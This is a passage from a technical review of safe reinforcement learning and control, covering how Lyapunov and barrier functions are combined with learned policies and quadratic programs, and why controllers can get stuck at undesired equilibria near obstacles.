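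Kushwaha and Biron's review finds three templates for combining the two functions with reinforcement learning: filters such as the joint program, critics with multipliers, and reward shaping. A critic is a network that estimates the long-run reward or cost from a given state. The critic methods put the conditions into the training objective and use Lagrange multipliers to penalize violations. Reward shaping adds terms for $V$ and $h$ to the reward. It is the easiest to add to an existing algorithm, but the trained policy may still violate a condition if the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. The review found little work that shapes rewards with both functions, which leaves the critic methods as the main alternative to filters.

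### An actor-critic with both conditions

Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, started from soft actor-critic and added the two conditions as separate constraints on the policy. The machine moves in discrete steps, from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$. The designer knows $f$ and $g$, and a Gaussian process estimates from data whatever part of the motion they leave out. The designer also supplies $h$ and requires

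$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le1,$$

so a vehicle may use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its remaining clearance in one step. Nobody has to supply a Lyapunov function. An extra critic $L$ learns the expected discounted sum of future distances from the desired state, and the policy has to satisfy $L(x_{t+1})\le(1-\beta)L(x_t)$ for some $\beta>0$.

Training enforces both inequalities on sampled states. Each update works as follows:

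1. The algorithm draws a batch of past states from memory.
2. For each state $x$ it takes the current policy's input, predicts the next state $\hat x$ with the model, and computes the violations $v_h=\max\{0,(1-\eta)h(x)-h(\hat x)\}$ and $v_L=\max\{0,L(\hat x)-(1-\beta)L(x)\}$.
3. It averages the violations over the batch and adjusts the policy to lower
$$-J+\lambda\bar v_h+\tfrac{\rho_h}{2}\bar v_h^2+\zeta\bar v_L+\tfrac{\rho_L}{2}\bar v_L^2,$$
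where $J$ is the ordinary objective of soft actor-critic.
4. It raises the multipliers $\lambda$ and $\zeta$ in proportion to the remaining violations and multiplies $\rho_h$ and $\rho_L$ by a factor above 1.

This is the augmented Lagrangian method. If the current clearance is 1 m, $\eta=0.1$ and the predicted clearance is 0.7 m, the violation is 0.2 m. While such violations persist, the method raises the penalty on them, so they take more and more away from the policy's reward. Much earlier work on constrained reinforcement learning limited only the total cost over a run, so a run with an unsafe moment could still meet the limit if the rest of it was safe. Here violations are never negative, so an average of zero means that every state in the batch satisfies the condition.

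The two conditions can still conflict after training, so Zhao and colleagues added a backup controller. It solves a quadratic program with the CBF conditions as constraints and a cost term that favours inputs that lower $L$. The CBF constraints include slack to keep the program feasible, so even the backup does not strictly guarantee safety. The rule for switching to the backup depends on the task. In a vehicle simulation, a person had to anticipate that the vehicle could get trapped near an obstacle and design a way out. When this happened, the backup took the largest allowed input as its reference to push the vehicle out, and the learned policy resumed once the vehicle was far enough away or a time limit had passed.

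In one test task, the policy drove that vehicle, which steers by turning, to a destination among obstacles. In the other, it set the speed of the fourth of five cars in a line to keep its distance from the third within a fixed range. The baselines were four published algorithms (LAC, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian) and a version of the method without the CLF condition. Over ten training runs per task, the full method collected more reward than all five baselines and broke the safety limits far less often than the four published algorithms. Zhao and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without arrival or collision rates. None of the four published algorithms used a barrier function, so the fairest comparison is with the version that lacked only the CLF condition. In the car task, violations fell quickly to zero with or without that condition, but the reward was higher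 with it.

### Learning a single certificate without a model

Du and colleagues made the critic itself a CLBF, a single function that covers both safety and convergence. They trained it only on observed transitions, without a model.

The method depends on how it records the end of a run. A state in the goal region counts as costing nothing from then on, and an unsafe state counts as costing $C$ per step forever. Everywhere else, the cost is the distance to the goal, at most $c_{\max}$. If the policy reaches the goal within $N$ steps, the discounted total is less than $c_{\max}(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$. If it enters an unsafe state within $N$ steps, the total is at least $C\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$. The two ranges do not overlap if

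$$C>\frac{c_{\max}(1-\gamma^N)}{\gamma^N},$$

and then a threshold on the critic's value separates the starting states that lead to the goal from those that lead to a crash. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, 200 steps per run and a largest distance cost of about 4.2, any $C$ above 1 satisfies this inequality. Du and colleagues used 2,000.

A second condition requires the critic's value to fall on average over the states a run visits before it ends. The changes along a run sum to the last value minus the first, so the value may rise in between. The condition stops counting a run once it enters the goal or an unsafe region, so a crash satisfies it just as reaching the goal does. Only the threshold distinguishes the two outcomes, and the theorem assumes that the learned critic satisfies this threshold at every state.

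Du and colleagues tested their method on flying a quadrotor in a vertical plane to a target between two obstacles and above the ground. During training, the critic's safety boundary moved closer to the real edges of the obstacles, but the critic still classified some unsafe states near the corner of one obstacle as safe. The method and two baselines, RSPO and SQRL, converged within 2,300 training runs, while a third, RCPO, had not converged after 3,000. The new method caused the fewest violations during training. Du and colleagues also flew the learned policies on a small real quadrotor, where theirs reached the target safely more reliably than the baselines, though they published flight paths and no success rates. When they tried separate critics for the CLF and the CBF instead, training failed to converge.

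### Reaching a region and staying there

So and Fan's 2023 paper *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy can reach a target region without settling in it. Their example is a mass on a line that should be at position 1. A policy trained to get there as soon as possible passes through at speed, turns around and passes through again, forever, while a policy trained to stay there arrives later and remains.

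Their policy minimises the total cost $\sum_k l(x_k)$ subject to $h(x_k)\ge0$ at every step, where $l$ is zero in the goal region and positive outside. The total cost of an infinite run is finite only if $l(x_k)$ tends to zero, so the state has to approach the region. The remaining cost falls by $l(x_k)$ at each step, much as a Lyapunov function does.

Multipliers work badly on this problem. They can only rise while any violation remains, as they do in the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic, and some starting states are hopeless, such as an aircraft already diving too steeply to pull out. The multiplier then grows without limit, and training either becomes unstable or neglects the goal. So and Fan replaced it with a budget $z$ for the total cost and trained the policy to minimise

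$$\max\Bigl\{\max_k\bigl(-h(x_k)\bigr),\ \sum_k l(x_k)-z\Bigr\}.$$

This number is zero or less exactly when the run is safe and stays within its budget. Each step uses $l(x_k)$ of the budget, so the next step begins with $z_{k+1}=z_k-l(x_k)$. The safety term dominates the maximum when the budget is large, and the cost term when it is small. The policy network receives both $x$ and $z$ and trains on many budgets with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. For each sampled state, bisection then finds the smallest budget that a safe run can stay within, and another network learns to predict this budget. Because $z$ is subtracted in the formula, an impossible constraint does not inflate the training signal as a growing multiplier would.

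So and Fan called the algorithm EFPPO. In the two hardest simulated tasks, a one-legged hopping robot with 12 state variables had to stop in a narrow strip without falling over, and an F-16 fighter with 17 state variables had to level off near the ground inside a flight corridor. The table gives the share of runs that broke no limit and the share that reached the goal region and stayed there. CPPO is an established method that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

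| Method | Hopper, safe | Hopper, settled | F-16, safe | F-16, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety penalty | 0% | 89% | 0% | 92% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 68% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 4% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| CPPO | 72% | 9% | 83% | 1% |
| EFPPO | 83% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

On the F-16, EFPPO was about as safe as CPPO and settled 70 times as often. The gap between EFPPO and plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty is much smaller, but finding that penalty takes trial and error; a weight of 10, for example, gave poor results. It may have been impossible to stay safe from some of the random starting states, so the best possible safety rate is unknown. The safety and settling rates also count different runs, so the share of F-16 runs that were both safe and settled could be anywhere between 67 and 82 per cent.

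A learned CLBF did badly even on the easy tasks. With a mass moving along a line, it settled in 18 per cent of runs, while EFPPO, CPPO and all three versions of PPO settled in every run. So and Fan attribute this partly to the CLBF's training, which needs samples from the set of states where safety is possible, a set nobody knows in advance for a complicated machine. They did not prove that their own policy converges, and left the stability of the constrained problem to later work.

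### Trajectories from a diffusion model

Cheng, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models*, went back to the CLBF and changed where its training data come from. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. Here the result is a whole trajectory, with its states and inputs over a fixed horizon. The algorithm uses a known model of the machine to score sampled trajectories and moves towards the high-scoring ones at each step. The score favours low cost and trajectories on which $V$ stays below its safety threshold. It also contains the factor

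$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac1{\gamma_2}\sum_t\max\{0,\ \dot V(x_t)+cV(x_t)\}^2\Bigr),$$

which lowers the score wherever $V$ falls too slowly. The finished trajectories then train the network for $V$, with penalties for a wrong value at the target, for values on the wrong side of the threshold and for slow decrease. The improved $V$ scores the next round.

Planning over a horizon can find a detour that a program solved one step at a time would miss, and it does not require control-affine dynamics. The exponential factor allows violations, as slack does, and its temperature $\gamma_2$ needs tuning like a penalty weight, although Cheng and colleagues also count the absence of slack as an advantage. On a simulated landing task, raising $\gamma_2$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the safety rate from 100 to 35 per cent. Lowering it to 0.01 kept every run safe but doubled the final distance from the target.

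Four of the simulated tasks, involving a self-balancing two-wheeled robot, a lander and two quadrotor models, had safety limits and allowed comparison with all the baselines. Each method was run from 20 starting states per task. The method kept 79 of its 80 runs safe, compared with 63 for an earlier learned CLBF enforced by a quadratic program, 59 for the same kind of diffusion planner without a CLBF, and 53 for model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon. On an F-16 model with 16 state variables, both diffusion methods kept every run safe, and the one with the CLBF ended closer to the target.

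Twenty runs is a small sample, and a controller that fails 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all of them. The method was also slower than the quadratic program, averaging 46 milliseconds against 10 over the seven control-affine tasks, and it took 257 milliseconds on the F-16.

The learned functions did not satisfy the CLBF condition everywhere. Uniform sampling of the state space found violations at 0.5 per cent of states for the two-wheeled robot and 2.4 per cent for the F-16. Cheng and colleagues accept this, because a finite number of samples cannot ensure that $V$ falls at every state. Their theorem covers the case where the condition fails only in a connected region of small volume $\epsilon$. It gives

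$$V(x(t))\le e^{-c_1t}V(x(0))+M\epsilon^{1/n}$$

for some positive $c_1<c$ and $M$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. The second term limits how close to the target the theorem can bring the system, and it shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With 16 state variables, halving the bad region reduces it by only 4 per cent, and halving the term itself takes a region 65,536 times smaller. The low violation rate on the F-16 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

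### Networks that satisfy the barrier condition by construction

Another approach still corrects the output at run time, but does so inside the network. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer has a valid CBF. The CBF condition and the input limits together give a list of linear inequalities $A(x)u\le b(x)$. If the network's raw output satisfies all of them, the last layer returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer computes a fixed set of candidates, keeps those that satisfy every inequality, and returns the one nearest to the raw output. For a vehicle with two inputs, the candidates are one point on each constraint's boundary line and the points where two lines cross. Ten constraints give at most 55 candidates, which the layer can check without a solver.

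Training adjusts the network with this layer in place, so the algorithm accounts for the correction from the start. A second network replaces a fixed function $\alpha$ and learns how strict the barrier condition should be at each state. Because the controller may switch abruptly between candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove forward invariance for discontinuous controllers, provided that every state has an input that satisfies all the inequalities.

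The new network was trained to imitate a simple controller that heads straight for the goal and ignores obstacles. The first task had two state variables and three obstacles, and each network was trained five times. Neither the new network nor a quadratic program violated any constraints. An ordinary network with a penalty for violations broke them in 2.7 per cent of test cases, and HardNet, an earlier design that also builds constraints into a network, did so in 3.0 per cent. The new network's mean squared deviation from the imitated controller was 226, compared with 379 for a quadratic program with a good fixed $\alpha$ and 1,095 for one with a poor $\alpha$.

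One example from this study supports the case against late correction. The new network avoided a gap between two obstacles where a controller could get trapped. An ordinary network with a filter added after training entered the gap and got stuck because the filter became active too late. Zhao and colleagues report that this combination generally gets stuck more often, but they give no rates. In a second task, a model aircraft with seven state variables and three inputs had to stay outside forbidden zones, and the new network again had no violations.

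The design does not guarantee that the system reaches the target set, because it contains no Lyapunov condition. A designer could add a CLF inequality, but the proof would then require the CLF and the control barrier function to be compatible.

### Proof between the samples

The main objection to learned certificates is that a condition that holds at every sampled state may fail between samples. If the designer knows how fast the condition can change between states, a fine enough grid of samples can rule out such failures, but the grid grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Ten values per variable give 10,000 points for a machine with four state variables and $10^{17}$ for the F-16, which has 17. Kushwaha and Biron add that a certificate may look valid on the states that the policy visits in training but fail on others.

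Verification answers this objection with a search for counterexamples. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied it to a spacecraft with a policy from deep reinforcement learning. Their certificate $V$ has to satisfy three conditions, with constants $\alpha>\beta$ and $\epsilon>0$:

- $V\le\beta$ at every permitted starting state,
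- $V\ge\alpha$ at every unsafe state,
- wherever $V\le\beta$ outside the goal region, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\epsilon$.

If $V$ starts at or below $\beta$, it stays below $\alpha$ until the run reaches the goal. If $V$ is also never less than $V_{\min}$, the run reaches the goal within about $(\beta-V_{\min})/\epsilon$ steps, which is 100 steps for $\beta=10$, $V_{\min}=0$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The conditions don't cover what happens after arrival, so they don't guarantee that the spacecraft stays at the goal.

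A verifier for neural networks then searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition, checking ranges of inputs instead of single samples. If it finds such a state, the state is added to the training data and the networks are retrained. If it can show that none exists, the certificate is proved for the model used. Verification can take a long time because it is NP-complete even for networks built from piecewise linear functions, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Mandal and colleagues kept their networks small and fixed the value of $V$ in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, which guarantees the second condition. For larger state spaces, they split the task among a sequence of certificates. With these measures they verified that the spacecraft would reach its destination and obey a nonlinear speed limit.

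The systems within reach of this kind of search are still small. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, describe existing frameworks as mostly limited to single machines with few state variables. The F-16 policies have no such proof. For teams of robots and lines of vehicles, Zhou and colleagues avoid one large certificate by giving each machine its own $V_i$ and $h_i$, with conditions that involve only its neighbours. Two robots might have to satisfy

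$$\dot V_1\le-2V_1+V_2,\qquad \dot V_2\le V_1-2V_2 .$$

Robot 1 may then move away from its goal for a while to let robot 2 pass, as long as $V_2$ is more than twice $V_1$. Adding the inequalities shows that $V_1+V_2$ still falls at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. If the robots move out of range of each other, the neighbour's term disappears, which only makes each condition stricter.

Training starts from a policy learned by reinforcement learning or by imitating a conventional controller. Counterexamples from the verifier are then used to refine the policy and the certificates together. The verified condition allows for errors in the system model. Zhou and colleagues then transfer the policies and certificates from a small group to a larger one whose parts have the same structure, so the verifier does not have to search the joint state of the larger group.

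## Does the system reach the target or stop elsewhere?

The vehicle that halts in front of the pillar comes to rest at $(4,0)$, on the pillar's surface. Its wheels drive it towards the bay at 0.5 m/s, the fastest the barrier condition allows, and the slope carries it back at the same speed. At that point $V=9$, so the CLF condition requires $V$ to fall by $cV=4.5$ per second. Because $V$ stays constant, the slack is 4.5.

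Tan and Dimarogonas show that at every undesired equilibrium of the joint program, the slack $\delta$ equals the full demanded rate of decrease, $\gamma(V)$. Here $\gamma$ is any strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$, such as $\gamma(V)=cV$. At an equilibrium $dV/dt=0$, so the relaxed CLF condition becomes $\gamma(V)\le\delta$. If this constraint were inactive, the program would use no slack and $\gamma(V)$ would have to be negative, which is impossible. The constraint is therefore active, which gives $\delta=\gamma(V)$. The CLF multiplier is $p\delta$, so the pull towards the target at the equilibrium has size $p\gamma(V)\|L_gV\|$.

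The barrier determines where such points can lie. At rest $dh/dt=0$, and the CBF condition becomes $\alpha(h)\ge0$, so the system never rests outside the safe set. The barrier is active at a resting point only if $h=0$. This gives two kinds of undesired equilibrium. At an interior equilibrium, away from the edge of the safe set, the pull towards the target exactly cancels the drift and the policy:

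$$f+g\pi=p\,\gamma(V)\,g\,L_gV^\top .$$

At a boundary equilibrium the barrier adds a push with multiplier $\lambda_2\ge0$:

$$f+g\pi=p\,\gamma(V)\,g\,L_gV^\top-\lambda_2\,g\,L_gh^\top .$$

"Undesired" here only means that $V$ is not zero. The car that follows a slower one at 10 m/s is at a boundary equilibrium that is acceptable to its driver.

### Stopping in open space

Multiplying the interior condition by the gradient of $V$ gives

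$$L_fV+L_gV\,\pi=p\,\gamma(V)\,\|L_gV\|^2 .$$

The left side is the rate at which $V$ would change if the machine executed the policy's output without correction. The right side is positive because $L_gV=0$ would imply $L_fV=0$, which the definition of a CLF rules out away from the target. The system can therefore stop in open space only where the policy alone would make $V$ increase.

The same equation limits how far interior equilibria can be from the target. If the ratio of $L_fV+L_gV\pi$ to $\|L_gV\|^2$ never exceeds $\bar v$, then every interior equilibrium satisfies $\gamma(V)\le\bar v/p$, so any $p$ above $\bar v/\gamma(r)$ puts all of them inside the target set $\{V\le r\}$. The scalar system that settled at $\pm1/\sqrt p$ is the simplest case.

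A larger $p$ thus moves interior equilibria towards the target, but it can also create them. Tan and Dimarogonas give the example of a robot with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, which should stop at position zero:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=x_2,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=x_1+u .$$

Without input, the robot accelerates away from zero. The example uses the policy $\pi=0$, the control Lyapunov function $V=\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12(x_2+\tfrac12x_1)^2$ and the decay rate $\gamma(V)=\tfrac37V$. The safe set is an ellipse that, at zero velocity, allows positions between $-7$ and 7.

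The first equation of motion requires $x_2=0$ at rest. The second then becomes $x_1=\tfrac{15}{112}\,p\,x_1^3$, with the solutions zero and

$$x_1=\pm\sqrt{\frac{112}{15\,p}} .$$

The two outer solutions lie inside the safe set exactly when $112/(15p)<49$, that is, when $p>16/105\approx0.152$. Below this value the target is the only interior equilibrium, and above it there are three, including the target.

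This is not a reason to choose a small $p$, because the robot then stops farther from the target. In the simulation with $p=0.1$, it ended at one of two points on the boundary of the safe set, which must be the positions $\pm7$ because the velocity is zero. The pull toward the target was too weak to stop it earlier, so the barrier stopped it at the edge. With $p=1$ it settled at about $\pm2.7$, and with $p=10$ at about $\pm0.86$. As in the scalar example, no $p$ brings it to zero, but a large enough $p$ brings it into a target set around zero. Here $\bar v\approx2.03$, so the bound puts the resting points at $V\le4.74/p$, and they lie at $V=4.67/p$.

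### Stopping against an obstacle

A larger $p$ often has no effect on boundary equilibria. Tan and Dimarogonas prove that if a boundary equilibrium exists for one $p>0$, it exists for every $p>0$, provided that $\nabla V=k\nabla h$ there with $k>0$ and that the drift does not carry the system away from the obstacle. When the cost includes a policy $\pi$, the drift is $f+g\pi$. Their example is $dx/dt=-x+u$ with an obstacle of radius 2 centred at $(0,4)$. In simulations with $p=1$, 10 and 100, one trajectory stopped at $(0,6)$, on the far side of the obstacle from the origin, and all the others reached the origin.

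In the yard, the condition on the drift determines whether $(4,0)$ is an equilibrium for every $p$. It is one if the policy outputs $(-2,0)$ at the pillar, because policy and slope together then carry the vehicle towards the surface at 1.5 m/s. If the policy outputs zero, the slope alone carries the vehicle away from the pillar at 0.5 m/s. The pull at $(4,0)$ is $27p$ metres per second, so it can hold the vehicle against the pillar only if $27p\ge0.5$, or $p\ge0.0185$. With $p=0.01$ the vehicle stops 68 cm behind the pillar, at an interior equilibrium.

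### Which stopping points attract

An equilibrium matters most if nearby states converge to it. For a system without drift, with $dx/dt=u$ and $\pi=0$, the program returns $u=-\lambda_1\nabla V+\lambda_2\nabla h$. The second term is perpendicular to the obstacle's surface, so the system moves along the surface in the direction that decreases $V$. An equilibrium on the boundary therefore attracts nearby states along the surface if $V$ has a local minimum along the surface there, and repels them if $V$ has a local maximum.

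Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found an attracting case in a very simple setting. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0,3)$, with

$$V=\tfrac12(6x_1^2+x_2^2),\qquad h=\tfrac12\left(x_1^2+(x_2-3)^2-1.5^2\right).$$

At $(0,4.5)$, the top of the disc, $\nabla V=(0,4.5)$ and $\nabla h=(0,1.5)$, so $\nabla V=3\nabla h$. Moving a small distance $s$ sideways in a straight line raises $V$ by $3s^2$ and $h$ by $\tfrac12s^2$. The machine must then descend to return to the surface, where $h=0$. Because $V$ changes three times as fast as $h$ in that direction, the descent lowers $V$ by $1.5s^2$, leaving a net increase of $1.5s^2$. The top is therefore a local minimum of $V$ along the surface, and it attracts nearby states.

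With the round function $V=\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, the sideways step raises $V$ by only $\tfrac12s^2$, and the descent still lowers it by $1.5s^2$. The top is then a local maximum, and the machine slides off it. In both cases, the net change in $V$ has the same sign as the curvature of $V$ along the tangent minus $k$ times the curvature of $h$.

| Function $V$ | Resting point | $k$ | Curvature difference | Nearby states |
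|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(6x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | $(0,\,4.5)$ | 3 | $6-3=3$ | converge to it |
| $\tfrac12(6x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | $(\pm1.37,\,3.6)$ | 6 | $1.8-6=-4.2$ | slide away |
| $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | $(0,\,4.5)$ | 3 | $1-3=-2$ | slide away |

With the elongated $V$, the two repelling points in the second row lie about 66 degrees to either side of the top and divide the disc's surface in two. A machine that touches the disc above them slides up to the top and stays there, while one that touches it below them slides past. The set of starting states that get stuck is large. Reis and colleagues point out that it even includes $(4,4)$, which is well to one side of the disc and more than 2.5 units from its surface.

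As stated, the paper's theorem requires the matrix of second derivatives of $V-kh$ to be positive in every direction. The paper's own example fails this requirement because the matrix has diagonal entries 3 and $-2$. However, the proof uses only the direction along the surface, which is the only one that matters.

A convex obstacle holds the machine if its surface is flatter than the level curve of $V$ that touches it. At the top of the disc, the level curve of the elongated $V$ has a radius of 0.75, half that of the disc, so the disc holds the machine. The level curve of the round $V$ has a radius of 4.5, so the machine slides off. In the yard, the level curves are circles around the bay, and the pillar always curves more sharply than the circle that touches its far side, so it doesn't hold the vehicle. A long flat wall in the same place would be flatter than any circle, and the vehicle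 would slide along it to the point nearest the bay and stop. This may be why Du and colleagues' quadrotor so easily got stuck in front of a wall.

### A test for machines with drift

Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, extend the test to general control-affine systems. Take the boundary condition from the start of this section, move everything to one side, and keep $\lambda_2$ fixed at its value at the equilibrium:

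$$F(x)=f+g\pi+\lambda_2\,g\,L_gh^\top-p\,\gamma(V)\,g\,L_gV^\top .$$

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at the equilibrium. The test uses the sign of $v^\top Jv$ for directions $v$ along the boundary. If $v^\top Jv$ is negative for every such direction, nearby states converge to the equilibrium. If it is positive for at least one, the equilibrium is unstable.

For the vehicle at $(4,0)$ with $p=1$ and a policy that outputs $(-2,0)$ in that area, the balance of forces gives $\lambda_2=27+1.5=28.5$. Along the surface, the pillar's curvature is 1 and that of $V$ is 1.5, so

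$$v^\top Jv=28.5\cdot1-4.5\cdot1.5=21.75 .$$

A sideways offset near the surface therefore grows at a rate of 21.75 per second. An offset of 1 mm reaches 10 cm in about a fifth of a second, and the vehicle drives round the pillar. A real vehicle is never exactly on the axis, so it would not stay at the stopping point. With a flat wall, the first term disappears and the rate becomes $-6.75$ per second, so the vehicle returns to the stopping point after every small push.

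The drift can make even a round pillar trap the vehicle. If the policy outputs nothing, the slope carries the vehicle back towards the axis behind the pillar, and $v^\top Jv=20.25p-0.5$. The vehicle is then trapped for $p$ between 0.0185 and about 0.0247. A repelling point can also delay the vehicle if $v^\top Jv$ is positive but small. At a rate of 0.05 per second, the offset would take a minute and a half to grow from 1 mm to 10 cm.

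With two state variables and inputs that act equally in all directions, only one direction runs along the boundary, so the sign settles the question. In higher dimensions the claim about instability is too strong. Suppose that along a two-dimensional surface $J$ has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $v=(1,1)$ the test gives $+1$, but both eigenvalues are $-1$, and small offsets grow at first and then die out. A designer can avoid this error by computing the closed-loop eigenvalues directly, and Reis and Aguiar also derive a formula for doing so.

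Corners where obstacles meet can be harder to escape than single obstacles. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) covers several overlapping obstacles. Each active barrier causes small offsets perpendicular to its surface to decay at the rate $\alpha'(0)$. If as many boundaries meet at an equilibrium as there are state variables, offsets decay in every direction, so the equilibrium must attract nearby states. If the yard's fence touched the pillar, and the policy and slope together pushed the vehicle into the corner between them, the vehicle would remain there for any choice of $V$.

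### Why an obstacle always forces a conflict

A better $V$ removes the attracting point in the example by Reis and colleagues, but no $V$ removes every conflict with a bounded obstacle that does not contain the target. The proof assumes that $V$ is a smooth CLF on the whole space, including inside the obstacle, and that $\nabla h$ does not vanish on the obstacle's surface.

1. The obstacle is closed and bounded, so $V$ has a largest value on it, at some point $x^*$.
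2. The point $x^*$ is not inside the obstacle. At an interior maximum $\nabla V$ would be zero, and no input could make $V$ fall.
3. At a maximum on the surface, $V$ does not change to first order along the surface, so $\nabla V=k\nabla h$. Since $V$ is no larger inside the obstacle and $h$ increases outwards, $k$ is positive.
4. Therefore $dV/dt=k\,dh/dt$ at $x^*$, whatever the input. The CLF condition requires $dV/dt<0$, while the CBF condition on the surface requires $dh/dt\ge0$.

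For the pillar, $x^*$ is $(4,0)$. For the disc and the elongated $V$, the largest value occurs at the two points $(\pm1.37,\,3.6)$.

The conflict forces the program to use slack at $x^*$, and for a system without drift and with $\pi=0$ it also forces an equilibrium there. The input is zero because both of its terms are perpendicular to the surface and the barrier allows no motion into the obstacle. Since $x^*$ maximizes $V$ on the obstacle, and therefore along its surface, this unavoidable equilibrium does not attract. Attracting equilibria come from the shape of $V$, the drift or the policy, which the designer can at least partly change.

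### A limit on every continuous controller

Using a different controller, even one without a Lyapunov function, cannot avoid the problem entirely. Tan and Dimarogonas note that in their example with the round obstacle, no smooth vector field can give global convergence, for topological reasons.

A loop of rope around the pillar, with a vehicle at every point, shows why. Suppose a continuous feedback law, with exactly one trajectory from each start, brought every vehicle safely to a stable resting point in the bay. Neighbouring vehicles would stay close together, so the rope would bend and stretch without tearing. It would never cross the pillar, because every vehicle is safe. After some finite time, all the vehicles would be close to the resting point, and the rope would fit into a small disc that does not contain the pillar. A closed rope around a pillar cannot get there without tearing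 or crossing it, so if every vehicle stays safe, at least one must fail to arrive. In three dimensions, the same argument works with a balloon around a ball-shaped obstacle.

The argument applies to any learned policy that is locally Lipschitz and depends only on the vehicle's position, with or without a filter. Training can teach such a policy to turn aside early, but there is always a starting position, between those from which it passes on the left and those from which it passes on the right, from which it does neither. At best, the failing starting positions form a thin set, like the axis behind the pillar, and a little noise in the vehicle's motion moves it off that set. Reis and Aguiar describe this as failure on a set of measure zero, provided that all the undesired equilibria are unstable and the vehicle does not get caught in another pattern, such as circling forever.

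### Switching and memory

A discontinuous controller can steer the vehicle around the pillar from every starting point. For example, it could pass the pillar on the left whenever $x_2\ge0$ and on the right otherwise. Two vehicles that start close together on opposite sides of the axis $x_2=0$ then drive apart, so the path does not depend continuously on the starting point there.

The difficulty arises near the axis, where the rule switches sides. If the position sensor is off by a few centimetres, the controller may steer a vehicle there left, then right, then left again, so that it shakes from side to side while driving towards the pillar. To prevent this, the controller can store its last choice and keep to that side unless the vehicle ends up more than, say, 20 cm beyond the axis on the other side. Smaller sensor errors then no longer change the decision. The rope argument does not apply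 to this controller, because two vehicles at the same position may have different stored sides and receive different inputs.

This kind of memory is compatible with the safety proof. The controller can be locally Lipschitz between switches, so $h$ stays non-negative there. A vehicle with limited speed also needs some time to cross a 20 cm gap, so it cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time. Barbosa and colleagues' chain of ellipsoids also uses memory, because the controller stores which ellipsoid the machine is in. Tan and Dimarogonas name switching controllers and time-varying barriers as open directions for combining safety with convergence from almost every initial state.

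### Starting from a controller that already lowers V

Interior equilibria exist only where the policy alone would make $V$ rise. Tan and Dimarogonas prevent these equilibria by using a nominal controller in the cost that satisfies the CLF condition when no obstacle is present, such as one from Sontag's formula. The rest of the joint program, including the slack, stays the same.

If the resulting feedback is locally Lipschitz, then for every $p$ the safe set is forward invariant and the target is the only interior equilibrium. The target is also locally asymptotically stable, because near it the barrier is inactive and the nominal input alone satisfies the CLF condition, so the program returns that input with zero slack. Boundary equilibria where $L_gh=0$ also disappear, but those where $L_gh\ne0$ may remain.

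In simulations with the nominal controller $u=-2x_1-x_2$ in the cost, the robot with the threshold of 16/105 reached position zero exactly for every $p$. For a system with $dx/dt=x+u$ and the obstacle centred at $(0,4)$, the nominal controller $-2x$ also removed the dependence on $p$, but the system could still get stuck at $(0,6)$. Tan and Dimarogonas also estimate a region of attraction, using a level set of $V$ within which the CLF condition holds. For this system, the estimated region has a radius of 3.3, compared with 2 for an earlier method. The estimate is cautious, since the known stopping point is 6 units from the origin.

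A learned policy does not usually satisfy the CLF condition everywhere, so it cannot simply replace the nominal controller. But the proof still works for a locally Lipschitz policy that makes $V$ decrease everywhere outside the target, even if more slowly than the condition demands, and keeps the system at rest at the target. A designer can check whether a trained network meets these requirements without considering any obstacle.

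If the network fails the check, two steps can replace the single correction. The first enforces the CLF condition strictly on the policy's output and ignores the obstacle, which is always feasible if the inputs have no limits. The second passes the result to the joint program as the nominal input. The slope then no longer carries the vehicle away in the 10 cm at the edge of the bay, as it did with slack, because the first step already commands 52.5 cm/s. The designer still has to verify that the first step gives a locally Lipschitz input, including at the target.

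The repair is worth its small drawback when the final position matters. Tan and Dimarogonas mention a docking spacecraft, which can avoid a collision and still fail its mission if it does not reach the right orientation precisely.

### Rotating the Lyapunov function

The remaining boundary equilibria occur where the pull towards the target and the push from the barrier act along the same line. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada remove them by rotating $V$ as the machine moves, replacing $V(x)$ with $V(Qx)$, where $Q$ is a rotation that starts as the identity. The program solves for the rate of rotation together with the input, and its objective penalises fast rotation. The method needs a $V$ that is not round, because rotating a round $V$ does not change it.

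A further function $D(x,Q)$ measures how far the gradients of $V$ and $h$ are from being parallel, and is zero only when they are parallel and positive otherwise. An additional barrier condition, imposed as a hard constraint, keeps $D$ above a small number $\epsilon$ near the obstacle. As the machine approaches the disc, the level curves of $V$ turn, and the machine slides round the disc instead of stopping on top.

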